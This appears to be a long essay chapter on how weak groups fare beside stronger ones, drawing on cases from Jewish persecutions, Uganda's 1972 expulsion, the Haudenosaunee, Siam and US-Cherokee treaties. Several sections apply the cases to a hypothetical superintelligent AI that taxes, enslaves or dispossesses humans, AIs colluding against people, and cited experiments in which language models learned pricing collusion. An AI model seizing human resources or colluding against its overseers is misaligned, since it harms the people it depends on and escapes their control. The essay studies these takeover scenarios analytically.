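### When the majority learned to lend

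The Reformation quite suddenly ended the special usefulness of Jewish moneylenders in Protestant German cities. The Catholic Church had forbidden Christians to lend money at interest but tolerated Jewish lenders, and moneylending had become the main occupation of German Jews. After the Reformation began in 1517, just over half of the cities came under Protestant rulers, who let Christians lend, so Jews there now had competitors. In Catholic cities the ban stayed and grew stricter. Becker and Pascali (2019), in *Religion, Division of Labor, and Conflict*, found that persecution shifted towards the Protestant areas, especially to cities where Jews had already been moneylenders.

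They recorded whether each of 1,298 cities killed or expelled Jews in each century from 1300 to 1700. They then compared the change in Protestant cities with the change in Catholic ones, which removes the effects of lasting differences between cities and of trends that affected all of them. After the Reformation, the chance that a Protestant city would persecute its Jews in a given century rose by 5.2 percentage points relative to a Catholic city. This is a big difference, since the average for all cities and centuries was 13 percent.

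The increase appeared only in cities with evidence of Jewish moneylending before 1500 and was largest where trade also dominated the economy. Becker and Pascali report that among those cities, the share that persecuted Jews in a given century rose from about 30 percent to 40 percent in Protestant areas and fell from about 40 percent to 10 percent in Catholic ones.

Martin Luther's preaching, an obvious alternative explanation, doesn't easily explain why the change was confined to moneylending cities. Late in life he urged rulers to burn synagogues and expel the Jews, but he wanted this everywhere. John Calvin, the other major Protestant reformer, was more accepting of lending at interest and less openly hostile to Jews. If hostile preaching had been the main cause, cities under Calvinist rulers should have changed less than Lutheran ones. They seem to have changed slightly more, though the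 difference is rarely statistically significant.

One weakness in the evidence on lending is that chroniclers probably wrote most about a Jewish community when something terrible happened to it, so they would tend to record its moneylending and its persecution together. Becker and Pascali address this by using a city's specialisation in trade to predict whether Jews lent money there, and they find a larger effect.

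Being useful also protected Jews much less than the comparison might suggest. Before the Reformation, cities with Jewish moneylenders persecuted Jews more often than other cities, perhaps because they had larger Jewish communities. Rulers charged Jews special taxes for protection, so they had a reason to let a mob attack now and then in order to charge more. Rulers sometimes expelled Jews and invited them back a few years later.

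### Cold summers and weak kings

Medieval kings had good reason to protect their Jewish subjects, because Jews collected interest from the whole population and the king could tax them almost as he liked. Yet rulers often failed to protect them, and Anderson, Johnson and Koyama (2017), in *Jewish Persecutions and Weather Shocks*, find that the weather was part of the reason.

One study compared 1,366 expulsions and attacks against Jewish communities in 936 European cities between 1100 and 1800 with growing-season temperatures reconstructed from tree rings, ice cores, pollen and old documents. In an ordinary five-year period, a city's Jewish community had about a 2 percent chance of persecution. If the previous five years had been about a third of a degree Celsius colder than usual, the chance rose to between 3 and 3.5 percent. Temperatures in later years had no effect, as expected if cold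 weather was the cause.

A drop of a third of a degree could ruin harvests if it lasted several seasons, leaving people eating their seed corn. Hungry people rebelled, and a weak king could not hold them off. He might also seize the Jews' property himself, because he was short of money or expected a mob to take it first. In Thompson's terms, the king had become less patient, because income he might never collect was worth little to him. The effect of cold weather was about twice as large under weak states. Legal limits on a ruler's power made no clear difference, which suggests that a useful minority needed a ruler strong enough to defend it more than it needed one bound by law.

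In France in 1320, the Jews' usefulness to the king was one reason his enemies attacked them. The king had let the Jews return in 1315 on condition that they lend money and help to fill his treasury. Years of terrible harvests followed. In 1320, bands of rebels known as the Shepherds' Crusade attacked royal castles in the north and killed Jews in towns across the south. The king protected Jews where he could, but not where his authority was weak. Some of the rebels understood that the king's taxes on Jewish lenders were in effect taxes on their borrowers.

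The effect of cold weather on persecutions of Jews shrinks by about half if we leave out the expulsions from Spain and Portugal in the 1490s, and it disappears after 1600, when states were stronger and markets better connected. It is also statistically insignificant when Anderson and colleagues use yearly data and allow for events that affected every city in the same year. Cold weather therefore explains only some of the persecutions, and it doesn't explain the hatred that made Jews the target.

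*Negative shocks and mass persecutions*, a study of the Black Death published in the *Journal of Economic Growth*, finds that the plague increased persecution of Jews overall, because Christians blamed them for it. But cities that lost a larger share of their people were less likely to persecute Jews, perhaps because the survivors needed the Jews' services more. It is also possible that a city with half its people dead could not organise a massacre.

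### Uganda, 1972

In August 1972 President Idi Amin of Uganda gave the country's Asians ninety days to leave. There were between 50,000 and 80,000 of them, mostly from families that had come from British India. They made up about 1 percent of the population but ran most of the country's trade and much of its industry, and by common estimates earned about a fifth of its income. Nearly all of them left, and most lost everything they owned. The government handed out more than 5,000 of their firms, farms and estates, many of them to soldiers and other supporters of Amin, who often sold off the stock and could not replace it. By the end of the decade manufacturing output had fallen by roughly two thirds. In the 1990s a later president, Yoweri Museveni, invited the Asians back and returned many of their properties.

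This is a serious problem for the idea that being useful keeps a group safe. Few minorities have been more useful to a country, yet the country drove them out and suffered badly as a result.

The case is less puzzling if usefulness means usefulness to the person who decides. Amin had taken power in a coup the year before, he depended on the army, and exiles invaded from Tanzania a month after he announced the expulsion. Shops and factories that he could hand out at once were worth more to him than taxes he might not stay in power to collect. Similarly, the American settlers who wanted Indian land did not bear most of the costs of the frontier wars. Uganda's Asians also failed Jha's tests, because soldiers could seize their wealth and their family businesses gave other Ugandans few ways to share in the profits. Jha names the South Asians of East Africa among the trading minorities that became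 targets.

Anyone can call a ruler impatient after he has seized something, and a theory that explains expulsions only in this way can't predict them. Kenya, next door, had a similar Asian minority and a more secure president. It pushed many Asians out of business through licensing rules but never expelled them all at once. That fits the theory, but it is only one comparison.

### Thompson's bargains with a superintelligence

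Thompson considers four situations, each leaving humans weaker than the one before, and his model of taxing and seizing is one of them. In the first, humans can still punish an AI, for example by fining it or limiting its electricity and computing power. The AI will buy zinc instead of stealing it if the punishment would leave it worse off than paying, and if it believes humans would carry the punishment out. Humans will punish a theft only if doing so leaves them better off than putting up with it, so they may well tolerate small thefts.

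Thompson next considers an AI that is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, each with its own territory. If one AI takes too much, humans can move some of their production to another that takes less. The condition for restraint has the same form as before, but T is now the smaller amount the AI takes to keep people from leaving, and s is its income after they leave. Thompson calls this a "market for theft". It doesn't help humans if the AIs collude or all take everything.

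When humans have nowhere to go, they depend on the AI's encompassing interest. In the last and worst case, the AI can take from humans only once, so it has no future taxes to protect. Even then, Thompson argues, it can't steal goods they haven't produced yet. If people make only enough to live on, the AI gains almost nothing by robbing them and would do better to ignore them. To get more zinc, it has to pay in advance. Thompson borrows this idea from the economist Peter Leeson's work on bandits and traders in precolonial west central Africa. The AI will pay if its patience is at least I/E, where I is what it gets by ignoring humans and E is what it gets from the trade. If ignoring them is worth 20 and trading is worth 30, it again needs a patience of 0.67.

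Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires an impatient AI that humans can neither punish nor escape. He thinks an AI is unlikely to be impatient, because software has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies in the future. He also warns against building AI systems that care only about the short term, which some safety researchers have proposed as a way to make AI less likely to seek power or resist shutdown. In his model, a powerful AI that cares only about this year has every reason to seize what it can.

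Long life doesn't guarantee patience in the model's sense, though. Suppose an AI could double its wealth every year by investing in factories and data centres. One unit of income today would become two next year, so the AI should value next year's income at half of this year's, however long it expects to live. Its d would be 0.5, and with the original numbers it would seize everything. Growth that fast may never happen, but superintelligence is one of the few things that could cause it. An AI that expected a rival to overthrow it, or humans to shut it down, would also be impatient, much like Amin.

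A different weakness of payment in advance is that a strong enough AI could force people to work instead. Thompson accepts that an AI with an encompassing interest might become a "rational slave-owner", and says that it would then provide food, health care and education to the extent that these paid for themselves. The history of slavery suggests that this may not be much. The United States, where owners came to rely on births for new workers, took in fewer than 400,000 captives from Africa, but had about ten times as many enslaved people by 1860. Britain's Caribbean colonies took in around two million, but had fewer than 700,000 enslaved people when Britain abolished slavery in the 1830s. Tropical disease and the brutal work of growing sugar explain much of the difference. But for most of that period planters could also buy replacements from slave ships, so although they badly needed labour,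 they had little reason to keep any particular worker alive.

### When the stronger party can do the work itself

An AI that can do human work is in the position of those planters, and its replacements for human labor may become almost free. In Thompson's condition, this raises s, the yearly income after a seizure, because the mines and farms keep producing without their former owners and workers. The other numbers in the table are unchanged, with S at 100 and T at 40.

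| Yearly income after seizure (s) | Patience needed to prefer taxing |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 35 | 0.92 |
| 40 | none is enough |

With s at 35, the AI taxes only if it discounts the future by no more than about 8 percent a year. With s at 40, its patience would have to be 1, which the model doesn't allow. It would collect 40 a year whether it taxed people or dispossessed them, and dispossessing them would bring in an extra 60 in the first year. Thompson excludes this case by assuming that the tax always brings in more than the AI could get after a seizure. But full automation would create roughly this situation, and people would then lose the protection however patient the AI was.

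Thompson answers that humans would still have a comparative advantage in some work, an idea that goes back to the economist David Ricardo in 1817. Suppose that in one hour an AI system can refine 10 kilograms of zinc or make 10 machine parts, while a person can refine 1 kilogram or make a tenth of a part. The AI is better at both, but it gives up one part for each kilogram of zinc it refines, while the person gives up only a tenth of a part. If the AI trades the person half a part for each kilogram of zinc, it saves half a part each time, and the person gets five times as many parts as he could have made in the same hour. The AI can then spend its time on things that only it can do.

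The argument is correct, but it doesn't show that the person earns enough to live on. The AI will never give more than one part for a kilogram of zinc, because it could refine the kilogram itself in the time it takes to make one part. An hour of human work is therefore worth at most one part, which the AI makes in six minutes. If running the AI costs 50 cents an hour, the person can't earn more than about 5 cents an hour.

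The argument from comparative advantage also shows only that trade is better than isolation, in which each side keeps its own resources and makes everything for itself. A much stronger party could instead take the resources that keep the weaker party alive. A hectare of good farmland might feed five people, but covered in solar panels it could power dozens of AI chips day and night. Suppose an AI would gain nothing by ignoring the people who live on that hectare, 5 a year by trading with them, and 50 a year by evicting them and using the land.

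People who expect advanced AI to have no use for humans often say that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), who founded the research group AI Impacts, argues that the main obstacle to trading with ants is communication. Ants could do plenty of work that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, mending small cracks and chasing other insects off crops. She estimates that a colony of a million could live on about $3 of sugar a day and might sweep the floor of a small cafeteria for $5. People can't get this work by force, because all they can take from ants is dirt and crumbs. But they also can't tell ants what they want or promise to pay them, and an ant may not be able to remember a deal. AI systems and humans can already talk to each other, so this obstacle wouldn't apply.

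Grace is probably right that we would trade with ants if we could talk to them, but communication doesn't help a party that has nothing the other side wants. She partly concedes this. Ants can do things that people can't, while AI systems will probably be able to do everything humans do at some point, and she accepts that humans would then be less useful to AI than ants could be to us. She points out that even a creature with no skills can agree to get out of the way in exchange for something, which may be easier for the stronger party than killing it. That is true if the creature has somewhere else to go, but the stronger party will give no more than it would spend on removing the creature by force, so the creature's leverage still shrinks as force becomes easier.

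Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from humans but harms them as a side effect, for instance through pollution, and suggests that humans could pay it to stop. But if the AI needs nothing from humans, they probably have nothing to pay it with. Even if they did, the AI would probably just take the payment without stopping.

### Horses, and what human work still earns

Horses and mules were a large American workforce that machines made obsolete. Farms kept about 26 million of them in the late 1910s and only about 3 million by 1960, after tractors, trucks and cars had taken over their work. A horse's work was no longer worth the cost of its feed, even though it could pull a plough as well as ever and presumably still had a comparative advantage, in Ricardo's sense, in something. Around 1915, farmers used roughly a quarter of the country's cropland to feed horses and mules. Machines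 let them grow food for people on that land instead. Owners bred fewer horses and sent many to slaughter. Today, people keep most of the country's horses because they enjoy riding and owning them.

Before the decline, the number of horses and mules in the United States rose about fivefold between 1840 and 1900. Railways replaced horses on long journeys but brought more goods and passengers to the stations, and horses had to carry them from there. An observer in 1900 would have had sixty years of evidence that machines increased demand for horses. High demand for human work today is therefore weak evidence about what will happen once AI can do nearly all of it, including the physical parts.

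Demand for human labor is still large. Employees' pay and benefits make up roughly half of US gross domestic income. The share was around 58 percent in 1970 and fell for decades before today's AI systems existed, so AI can't be the only cause. A falling share doesn't mean pay is falling, since profits may be growing faster. Anyone who seized the American economy today would lose most of its output if the workers stopped working.

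Workers who lose their jobs to AI are better placed than the horses were, because they can learn new work, at least while there is some that AI can't do more cheaply. People can also own businesses, land and housing, whose owners receive much of the income that doesn't go to workers. Those who own enough can live without working, as long as the law protects their property.

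## Rivals and outside guarantors

A third power can protect a weaker party either as the stronger party's rival or as a guarantor. If the stronger party has a rival, the weaker party can threaten to switch sides and take its trade, land or soldiers with it. A guarantor promises to enforce an arrangement between the two parties. Either way, the weaker party depends on the third power's strength, which that power may want to use for something else.

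### The Haudenosaunee between France and Britain

The Haudenosaunee, whom Europeans called the Iroquois, were a league of five nations living south of Lake Ontario, between French Canada and English New York. Both colonies wanted the beaver furs that passed through Haudenosaunee country, and each wanted to keep the league's warriors from siding with the other.

In 1684 the governor of New France, Joseph-Antoine de la Barre, marched on the Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) with nearly 1,000 French soldiers and several hundred Indigenous fighters. *Iroquoia*, a history from Cornell University Press, reports that Haudenosaunee leaders told the governor of New York they were "a small people" who had put their land under English protection, and that if he failed to protect them the French would get all the beaver. When the New York governor's interpreter announced that the Haudenosaunee belonged to the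 king of England, the Onondaga leader Otreouti advised his colleagues to treat this as the talk of a drunk. He then told La Barre, whose army was by now sick and hungry, that his people were born free, depended on neither governor and would trade with whomever they liked.

La Barre went home, but between 1687 and 1696 armies under later French commanders destroyed Seneca, Mohawk, Oneida and Onondaga villages and crops. The English, whose own campaigns kept failing, gave these nations very little help.

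In 1701 the league made peace with the French at Montreal while keeping its alliance with the English. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Peace of Montreal 1701*, the league promised to stay neutral in any war between the two empires and accepted a French settlement at Detroit. In return it could trade freely and buy French goods more cheaply. Its leaders expected the English to defend hunting grounds some 800 miles across.

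More than forty years of relative peace followed. France had removed a dangerous enemy from England's side, England had kept a trading partner, and each knew that bullying the league might drive it to the other. Nobody had to enforce this peace, but it depended on the presence of both empires. World History Commons' *Analyzing Treaties between the Iroquois Confederacy and the English Colonies* recounts that the league eventually gave up its neutrality in the Seven Years' War and sided with the British. The British conquered New France in 1760, so the league had helped to remove Britain's rival, whose presence had given it much of its bargaining power.

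### The end of the middle ground

A similar balance existed further west, around the Great Lakes. In *The Middle Ground* (1991), the historian Richard White describes how Algonquian villagers and the French built up shared customs there. Each side tried to persuade the other by appealing to what it thought were the other's values. They often got those values wrong, but a misunderstanding could still work if both sides accepted it. For instance, the villagers called themselves children of the French governor, which the French took to imply obedience, while the villagers meant that he owed them gifts and protection.

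White thinks the middle ground could exist only where power was roughly balanced, each side needed something the other had, and neither could raise enough force to get its way. He writes that whites "could neither dictate to Indians nor ignore them". The historian Philip Deloria also stresses the balance of power in *What Is the Middle Ground Anyway* (2006). He says individual acts of domination were fairly common, but the idea of a middle ground depends on roughly equal power overall.

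The balance survived the fall of New France because Britain took over the French role, reluctantly at first. After American independence, British officials in Canada supplied the nations resisting the United States, and the Shawnee leader Tecumseh fought on the British side in the War of 1812. At the peace talks in 1814, Britain asked for a permanent Indian territory between Canada and the United States, then dropped the demand. The treaty required the United States to restore the nations' pre-war rights, but Britain never enforced that provision.

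After 1815 the United States no longer had to compete with rival powers for Native alliances. This fits Spirling's finding that the terms of American treaties with Native nations became harsher in the 1820s, though the growing number of settlers may explain part of the change.

### What Siam gave up

Siam, now Thailand, was the only country in Southeast Asia to escape colonial rule. By the late 1880s it lay between British Burma and Malaya on one side and French Indochina on the other. King Chulalongkorn hoped Britain would help him against France, but when French gunboats forced their way up the river to Bangkok in 1893, Britain advised him to accept the French terms. He gave up his lands east of the Mekong, which make up most of modern Laos.

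Three years later, Britain and France promised each other not to send troops into the basin of the Chao Phraya river, the heart of Siam, without the other's consent. They made no such promise about the outer provinces. Siam ceded more land to France in 1904 and 1907, and four Malay states to Britain in 1909. Between 1867, when it gave up its claim to most of Cambodia, and 1909, Siam lost roughly 450,000 square kilometres, nearly half of the territory it had claimed. Many of the lost districts were tributary states that Bangkok had barely governed. What Siam received for the later concessions included a British railway loan and more authority for its courts over foreign subjects.

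Siam survived partly because its neighbours, Britain and France, were rivals and partly because they reached an agreement. British firms already handled most of Siam's foreign trade, and conquering the centre of the country would have gained Britain little except a long border with France.

### When rivals divide the weak

In 1772, by contrast, Poland's neighbours Russia, Prussia and Austria agreed that each would take a piece of the country, so that none would gain on the others. Poland tried to split them in 1790 by allying with Prussia. When Russia invaded two years later, Prussia refused to help, and in 1793 it joined Russia in a second partition. After a third partition in 1795, no Polish state remained, and the three powers soon agreed to suppress the kingdom's name as well.

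European governments divided Africa on a much larger scale. At the Berlin conference of 1884–85, fourteen powers, none of them African, agreed that a government claiming a stretch of coast had to notify the others and establish some authority there. Pairs of governments negotiated most of the borders later. An African ruler who asked one European power for help against another might find that the two had already agreed whose sphere he was in. By 1914 only Ethiopia and Liberia were independent. Ethiopia had defeated an Italian army in 1896, partly with weapons from Italy's rivals France and Russia.

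Whether rivals partition a country or spare it can depend on the cost of guarding their new common border. Suppose a country is worth 100 to two empires, and each would spend 10 to conquer half of it. Partition would give each empire 40 before the cost of guarding the border. If that cost is 30 each, they still gain 10 and will divide the country. If it is 50, they do better to leave the country alone, as Britain and France did with central Siam. But each also has to trust the other not to take the whole country.

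The political scientist Tanisha Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, argues that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, die because of this lack of trust. Neither rival can credibly promise to spare the buffer, so each is tempted to take it first. Fazal counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. She found that buffer states were significantly more likely to die than others, even after she allowed for their power and alliances. A state's own power was only loosely related to its survival. Douglas Lemke's *How States Die* uses a wider definition that includes many more dead states, and finds no relation between strength and survival.

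Fazal's comparison doesn't show whether a second powerful neighbour would help a group that already has an overwhelming one. It seems to count heavily against playing off rivals, since buffer states are the ones with rivals to play off, but it compares them with all other states, including remote ones that no great power could easily reach. The American Indian nations did worse when they had only one powerful neighbour.

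In *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), Fazal reports that a state disappeared every three years on average from 1816 to 1945, at a time when the world had about a third as many states as today. About a quarter of all states in that period were destroyed by force at some point. African and Asian countries that had only trade agreements with the European empires were more likely to disappear than those that hosted the empires' embassies and consulates. Britain, for example, signed treaties with Indian states such as Punjab but never set up diplomatic missions there. But Britain may have withheld embassies from places it already hoped to conquer, so recognition itself may not have protected anyone.

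About half of the states that have lost their independence by force since 1816 later regained it. Poland regained its independence in 1918, after 123 years, when all three empires that had divided it were collapsing.

### A guarantee for every state

Violent state death nearly stopped after 1945. Fazal credits a shared rule that states may not take each other's land by force. The United Nations Charter contains the rule, but the United States did most of the enforcement. In Columbia Law School's *Professor Monica Hakimi on Territorial Conflict and International Law*, Hakimi says that American security guarantees protected dozens of countries. The United States also led the coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991. It could take on this role partly because it had finished its own expansion and wanted a stable world to trade in.

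In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, Dan Altman (2020) doubts that the norm had so large an effect. He finds that attempts to conquer whole states became rare, but attempts to seize parts of them remained fairly common. Governments increasingly picked small, thinly populated places with no garrison and then tried to avoid a war. He concludes that states have mainly become more reluctant to start wars, but still take land when they think they can get away with it.

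Russia's attempt to conquer all of Ukraine in 2022 was therefore unusual even by Altman's account. Most UN members rejected its annexations, and Western countries sent Ukraine weapons and imposed sanctions on Russia but did not fight. A guarantor's promise is weakest against an opponent with nuclear weapons, and Fazal herself thought defending the norm was probably not worth a third world war.

The United States, the main guarantor, has also become a threat. In January 2026 American forces captured the president of Venezuela, and President Trump was considering taking over Greenland, which belongs to Denmark. The United States and Denmark are both in NATO, and an attack on Greenland would have destroyed the alliance from within, as the law site Just Security pointed out. Denmark had no stronger power to appeal to, because the strongest member of its alliance was making the threats.

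In early December 2026, with the war in Ukraine still going on, negotiators were discussing postwar security guarantees but had no date for further talks with Russia (Fenbert, *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions*, 2026). The previous month, Ukraine had rejected an American proposal to redraw the borders of two regions so that Russia could claim to have captured all of both, according to Meduza's *Ukraine rejects U.S. proposal to redraw Donetsk and Luhansk borders* (2026). The University of Maryland's *The Price of Peace in Ukraine* argues that accepting a new border could end the war. Fazal warns that accepting even a limited conquest may do lasting damage to the norm against it. Both could be right, because the people who would gain from peace in Ukraine mostly live in different countries from those who would be less safe afterwards.

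### Three promises to smaller groups

Guarantees can also protect a group inside a state. The Åland Islands lie between Sweden and Finland, and nearly all the islanders spoke Swedish. They asked to leave newly independent Finland and join Sweden. In 1921 the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, let Finland keep the islands on condition that it protected the islanders' language, land and self-government. Ten countries also signed a treaty that kept soldiers and forts off the islands.

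The League could hear complaints from the islanders but had no troops to send. It dissolved in 1946, yet the settlement is still in force. Finland wrote the terms into its own law and can't change the islands' autonomy without the consent of their parliament. Finland has given up very little under this arrangement, because the islanders are about half a percent of its population and Swedish was already one of its official languages. In return, it got undisputed ownership of the islands and good relations with Sweden. It kept the islands demilitarised even when it joined NATO in 2023.

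The League's minority treaties imposed more on less willing governments. From 1919 Poland, Czechoslovakia, Romania and several of their neighbours had to promise equal rights and some schooling in minority languages in return for recognition or new territory. A minority could petition the League, but only a member of its Council could bring a formal case, and members rarely wanted to quarrel with a useful ally over its minorities. The League received hundreds of petitions, and the Council took up only a few. About a third of Poland's people belonged to minorities, so the treaty affected it far more than Åland's autonomy affected Finland. Poland also resented having to follow rules that Britain and France did not, and it stopped cooperating in 1934 without being punished.

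One petition did succeed for a while. In 1933 Franz Bernheim, a Jewish warehouse worker, complained that Germany's new anti-Jewish laws broke a German-Polish agreement on the region of Upper Silesia. Germany suspended the laws in its part of the region until the agreement expired in 1937. Germany probably gave way because the same agreement protected Germans on the Polish side of the border, who would have suffered if it collapsed.

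Hong Kong's guarantor was Britain, its former ruler. In the Joint Declaration of 1984, China promised that after taking over in 1997 it would leave Hong Kong's economic system, courts and freedoms unchanged for fifty years. The agreement had no court or arbitrator to settle disputes, and Britain was never going to fight to enforce it. China's main reason to comply was economic. In 1997 Hong Kong was China's main source of foreign capital, and its economy was almost a fifth the size of China's. By 2020 Hong Kong's economy was only about 2 percent the size of China's.

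In 2020 China imposed a national security law on Hong Kong after huge protests, and in 2021 it cut the elected seats in the legislature from half to less than a quarter. Britain called this a breach and opened a route to citizenship, which well over 150,000 people have used to move there. Leaving is the protection in Thompson's model of exit, but emigrants can't take their city's self-government with them. In February 2026 a Hong Kong court sentenced Jimmy Lai, the founder of the city's main pro-democracy newspaper, to twenty years in prison. Hong Kong still has its own currency, low taxes and commercial courts, which China finds useful, and most residents have kept their property but lost nearly all their influence.

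### When a patron makes things worse

A foreign protector can also give a government a reason to attack a minority. The political scientist Harris Mylonas studied this in *The Politics of Nation-Building* (2012), using data on about ninety minority groups in the Balkans after the First World War. He sorts government policies into three kinds. Accommodation lets a minority keep its own schools and institutions, assimilation presses it to become like the majority, and exclusion ranges from segregation to expulsion and killing.

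In his theory, governments usually try to assimilate a minority that has no foreign patron. If an ally backs the minority, they tend to accommodate it to protect the alliance. If an enemy backs it, they see it as a possible fifth column. In that case, a government content with its borders will try to assimilate the group quickly, while one that wants to change them is more likely to exclude it.

The Greeks of Anatolia had a patron of this last kind. Greece landed an army at Smyrna in 1919, partly in their name, and lost the war that followed. Most Anatolian Greeks fled, and in 1923 Greece and Turkey agreed to a compulsory population exchange that uprooted about 1.2 million Orthodox Christians and 400,000 Muslims. Ottoman persecution of the Greeks had begun before the landing, so Greek backing can't explain all that they suffered. Foreign states may also choose to back minorities that are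 already in trouble, which would make patrons look more harmful than they are.

### Would AI systems compete for human support?

Today people have some of the advantages the Haudenosaunee had in 1701. AI companies compete for customers, electricity and government contracts, and anyone who dislikes one company's terms can usually go to another. If AI systems with their own goals gained most of the power, several of them might still want things humans control, such as land, legal permission or political support.

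Suppose human support is worth 20 a year to whichever system gets it. Two systems that compete will bid the price up to nearly 20, and humans will receive almost all the value. If the systems agree never to bid more than 2, they share a profit of 18 a year. Either could cheat by bidding slightly more than 2 and taking the whole 18 this year, but competition would then return and wipe out its later profits. With n systems, each one's share of the agreement is worth (18/n)/(1 − d), where d is again its patience. The agreement holds if this is at least 18, or

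d ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Two systems need a patience of 0.5 to collude, while ten need 0.9, so humans would be better off with many competing systems than with two. In Thompson's model, patience leads a single powerful AI to tax people instead of robbing them, but here it helps several AIs collude against them.

Experiments suggest that software can learn this kind of restraint by itself. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to collude. They learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish a rival's price cut with a temporary price war. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer (2024) found that language models also set high prices, and that small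 changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high those prices were.

Models also differ in how well they cooperate. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes (2024) had groups of agents play a game in which giving to others leaves the giver with less but benefits the group. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents did much better than groups of GPT-4o agents. All of these systems are far weaker than current ones, and setting prices for imaginary goods is very different from dividing up the world. Still, the experiments show that rivals can stop competing without a meeting like the Berlin conference.

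Powerful AI systems might find it easier to reach an agreement than European empires did. Copies of one model would probably have similar goals and could predict each other well. Systems that could inspect each other's code might solve the commitment problem among themselves, while humans would have no comparable way to bind them. But systems with different goals could hide their plans from each other, and even if they agreed to divide resources, each would still face the risk that another was growing faster.

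Competition between AI systems also has dangers for humans. If one system protects humans and another regards it as an enemy, the second may treat people the way the governments Mylonas studied treated minorities backed by hostile states. Humans could also end up like a buffer state, with each system seizing farmland and power stations mainly to keep the other from using them.

### Who could act as guarantor?

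A government could promise to punish any AI system that broke an agreement with people. But if it relied on other AI systems to do it, those systems might share the offender's goals, especially if they were copies of the same model. It could also keep some forces that work without AI, but they would be expensive and probably much weaker than the systems they were supposed to restrain.

The other candidate is an AI system that wants to protect people. If it were the strongest system, humans would depend on its goals staying the same, much as Denmark depended on American policy. A weaker protector might be enough if everyone else had to give up little. Sweden cared about the Åland islanders but did not have to threaten Finland with war over them, because Finland wanted good relations with Sweden and the islanders' demands were small enough to meet. Similarly, very rich AI systems might leave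 humans half a percent of the world's resources to stay on good terms with a system that cared about humans, provided that they wanted something from that system.

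## Treaties and courts

A weaker party that has no outside guarantor can sometimes sue the stronger party in the stronger party's own courts. This works only if the stronger party has put a promise in writing and its judges are willing to enforce it. The United States signed several hundred treaties with American Indian nations and broke many of them. More than a century later, its courts began to enforce some of the treaty rights that remained.

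### A ruling that nobody enforced

In the late 1820s the Cherokee Nation had a written constitution and governed territory that Georgia claimed. Georgia wanted the land, especially after prospectors found gold there. The state declared the Cherokee government abolished, began handing out Cherokee land to white citizens, and made it a crime for white people to live in the Nation without a state licence. Samuel Worcester, a missionary who advised the Cherokee leaders, refused to get one. A Georgia court sentenced him to four years of hard labour, and the Cherokees hired lawyers for his appeal.

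In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), Chief Justice John Marshall held that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee country. Much of his opinion concerns the wording of a 1785 treaty in which the Cherokees accepted American protection, received land "allotted" to them as "hunting grounds", and gave Congress the power of "managing all their affairs". On a literal reading, they had given up their government. Marshall pointed out that the chiefs signed with marks and probably couldn't read English. He reasoned that they cared about where the boundary ran and would never knowingly have surrendered their government in an article about trade. He therefore read the words as the Cherokees would have understood them. He added that a weak state can accept a strong one's protection "without stripping itself of the right of government".

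Georgia ignored the ruling. According to the New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Worcester v. Georgia*, President Andrew Jackson wrote that the decision "has fell still born" because the Court could not make Georgia obey. Jackson never had to defy a direct order, because the Court's term had ended and Worcester accepted a pardon in January 1833, before the Court could take the matter further. By then Jackson was in a dangerous dispute with South Carolina over tariffs and did not want to fight Georgia as well.

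In 1835 a small Cherokee faction signed a treaty agreeing to leave their land. The Nation's elected leaders rejected it, but the US Senate ratified it by a single vote. In 1838 soldiers rounded up almost all the Cherokees and marched them to what is now Oklahoma. By the usual estimate, about 4,000 of some 16,000 died.

### When Congress broke its own promises

Seventy years after *Worcester*, which was about a state, the Court had to decide whether a treaty could protect Indians from Congress. In 1867 the Kiowa and Comanche had accepted a reservation, also in present-day Oklahoma, on the condition that none of the shared land could be sold unless three quarters of the adult men signed. In 1892 federal commissioners collected 456 signatures on an agreement to sell more than two million acres for $2 million. The government's local agent certified 562 adult men, which made 456 signatures enough.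 But payment records from a few months later listed 639 men aged 21 or over, so the agreement was at least 23 signatures short. The tribes also said that the interpreters had promised them $2.50 an acre, when the price was about $1.

Congress heard these objections and went ahead anyway. In 1900 it attached the agreement to a bill about a different reservation, in Idaho. A Kiowa leader named Lone Wolf sued, and the government opened the land to settlers while his appeal was pending.

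Lone Wolf lost unanimously in the U.S. Supreme Court. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the justices held that Congress could break an Indian treaty and that courts had to presume it acted "in perfect good faith". They declined to consider the alleged fraud or the missing signatures, called the sale "a mere change in the form of investment" of the tribes' property, and said the tribes could ask Congress for relief if it had injured them. They reasoned that Indians were wards of the nation, whose weakness gave the government a duty to protect them and therefore power over their land. Marshall had argued that accepting protection left the Cherokees' government intact, but the Court now treated protection as the reason Congress didn't need the tribes' consent.

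The sale was part of a wider policy that Congress had set out in the Dawes Act of 1887. The Supreme Court Historical Society's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock (1903)* (2025) describes how the act broke up reservations into individual parcels to promote private ownership. Some of the policy's supporters sincerely believed that private farms would make Indians prosperous. The government usually held each parcel in trust for 25 years and sold the "surplus" land to settlers. When the trust ended, the owner could sell the parcel and the state could tax it, and many families lost their parcels to debt, unpaid taxes or fraud. Tribes held about 138 million acres in 1887 and had lost some 90 million of them by 1934, when Congress ended the policy.

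### What the treaties failed to save

*Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples* (Farrell, Burow and colleagues, 2021) compares the earliest recorded lands of nearly every documented tribe in the contiguous United States with the lands tribes have today. The area with at least one tribe on it shrank by 93.9 percent. If each tribe's territory is counted separately, even where territories overlapped, the loss is 98.9 percent. About 42 percent of the tribes have no land that the federal government or a state recognises. The others have on average 2.6 percent of their former area, but the median is 0.4 percent, because a few tribes kept far more than the typical one.

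The tribes' remaining land is also worse in some respects than their former lands. It has nearly two more days a year above 100°F (38°C), gets 23 percent less rain and snow, and is 19 percent less likely to lie over oil and gas. It is lower and flatter, which is good for farming, though the dry climate offsets some of that advantage.

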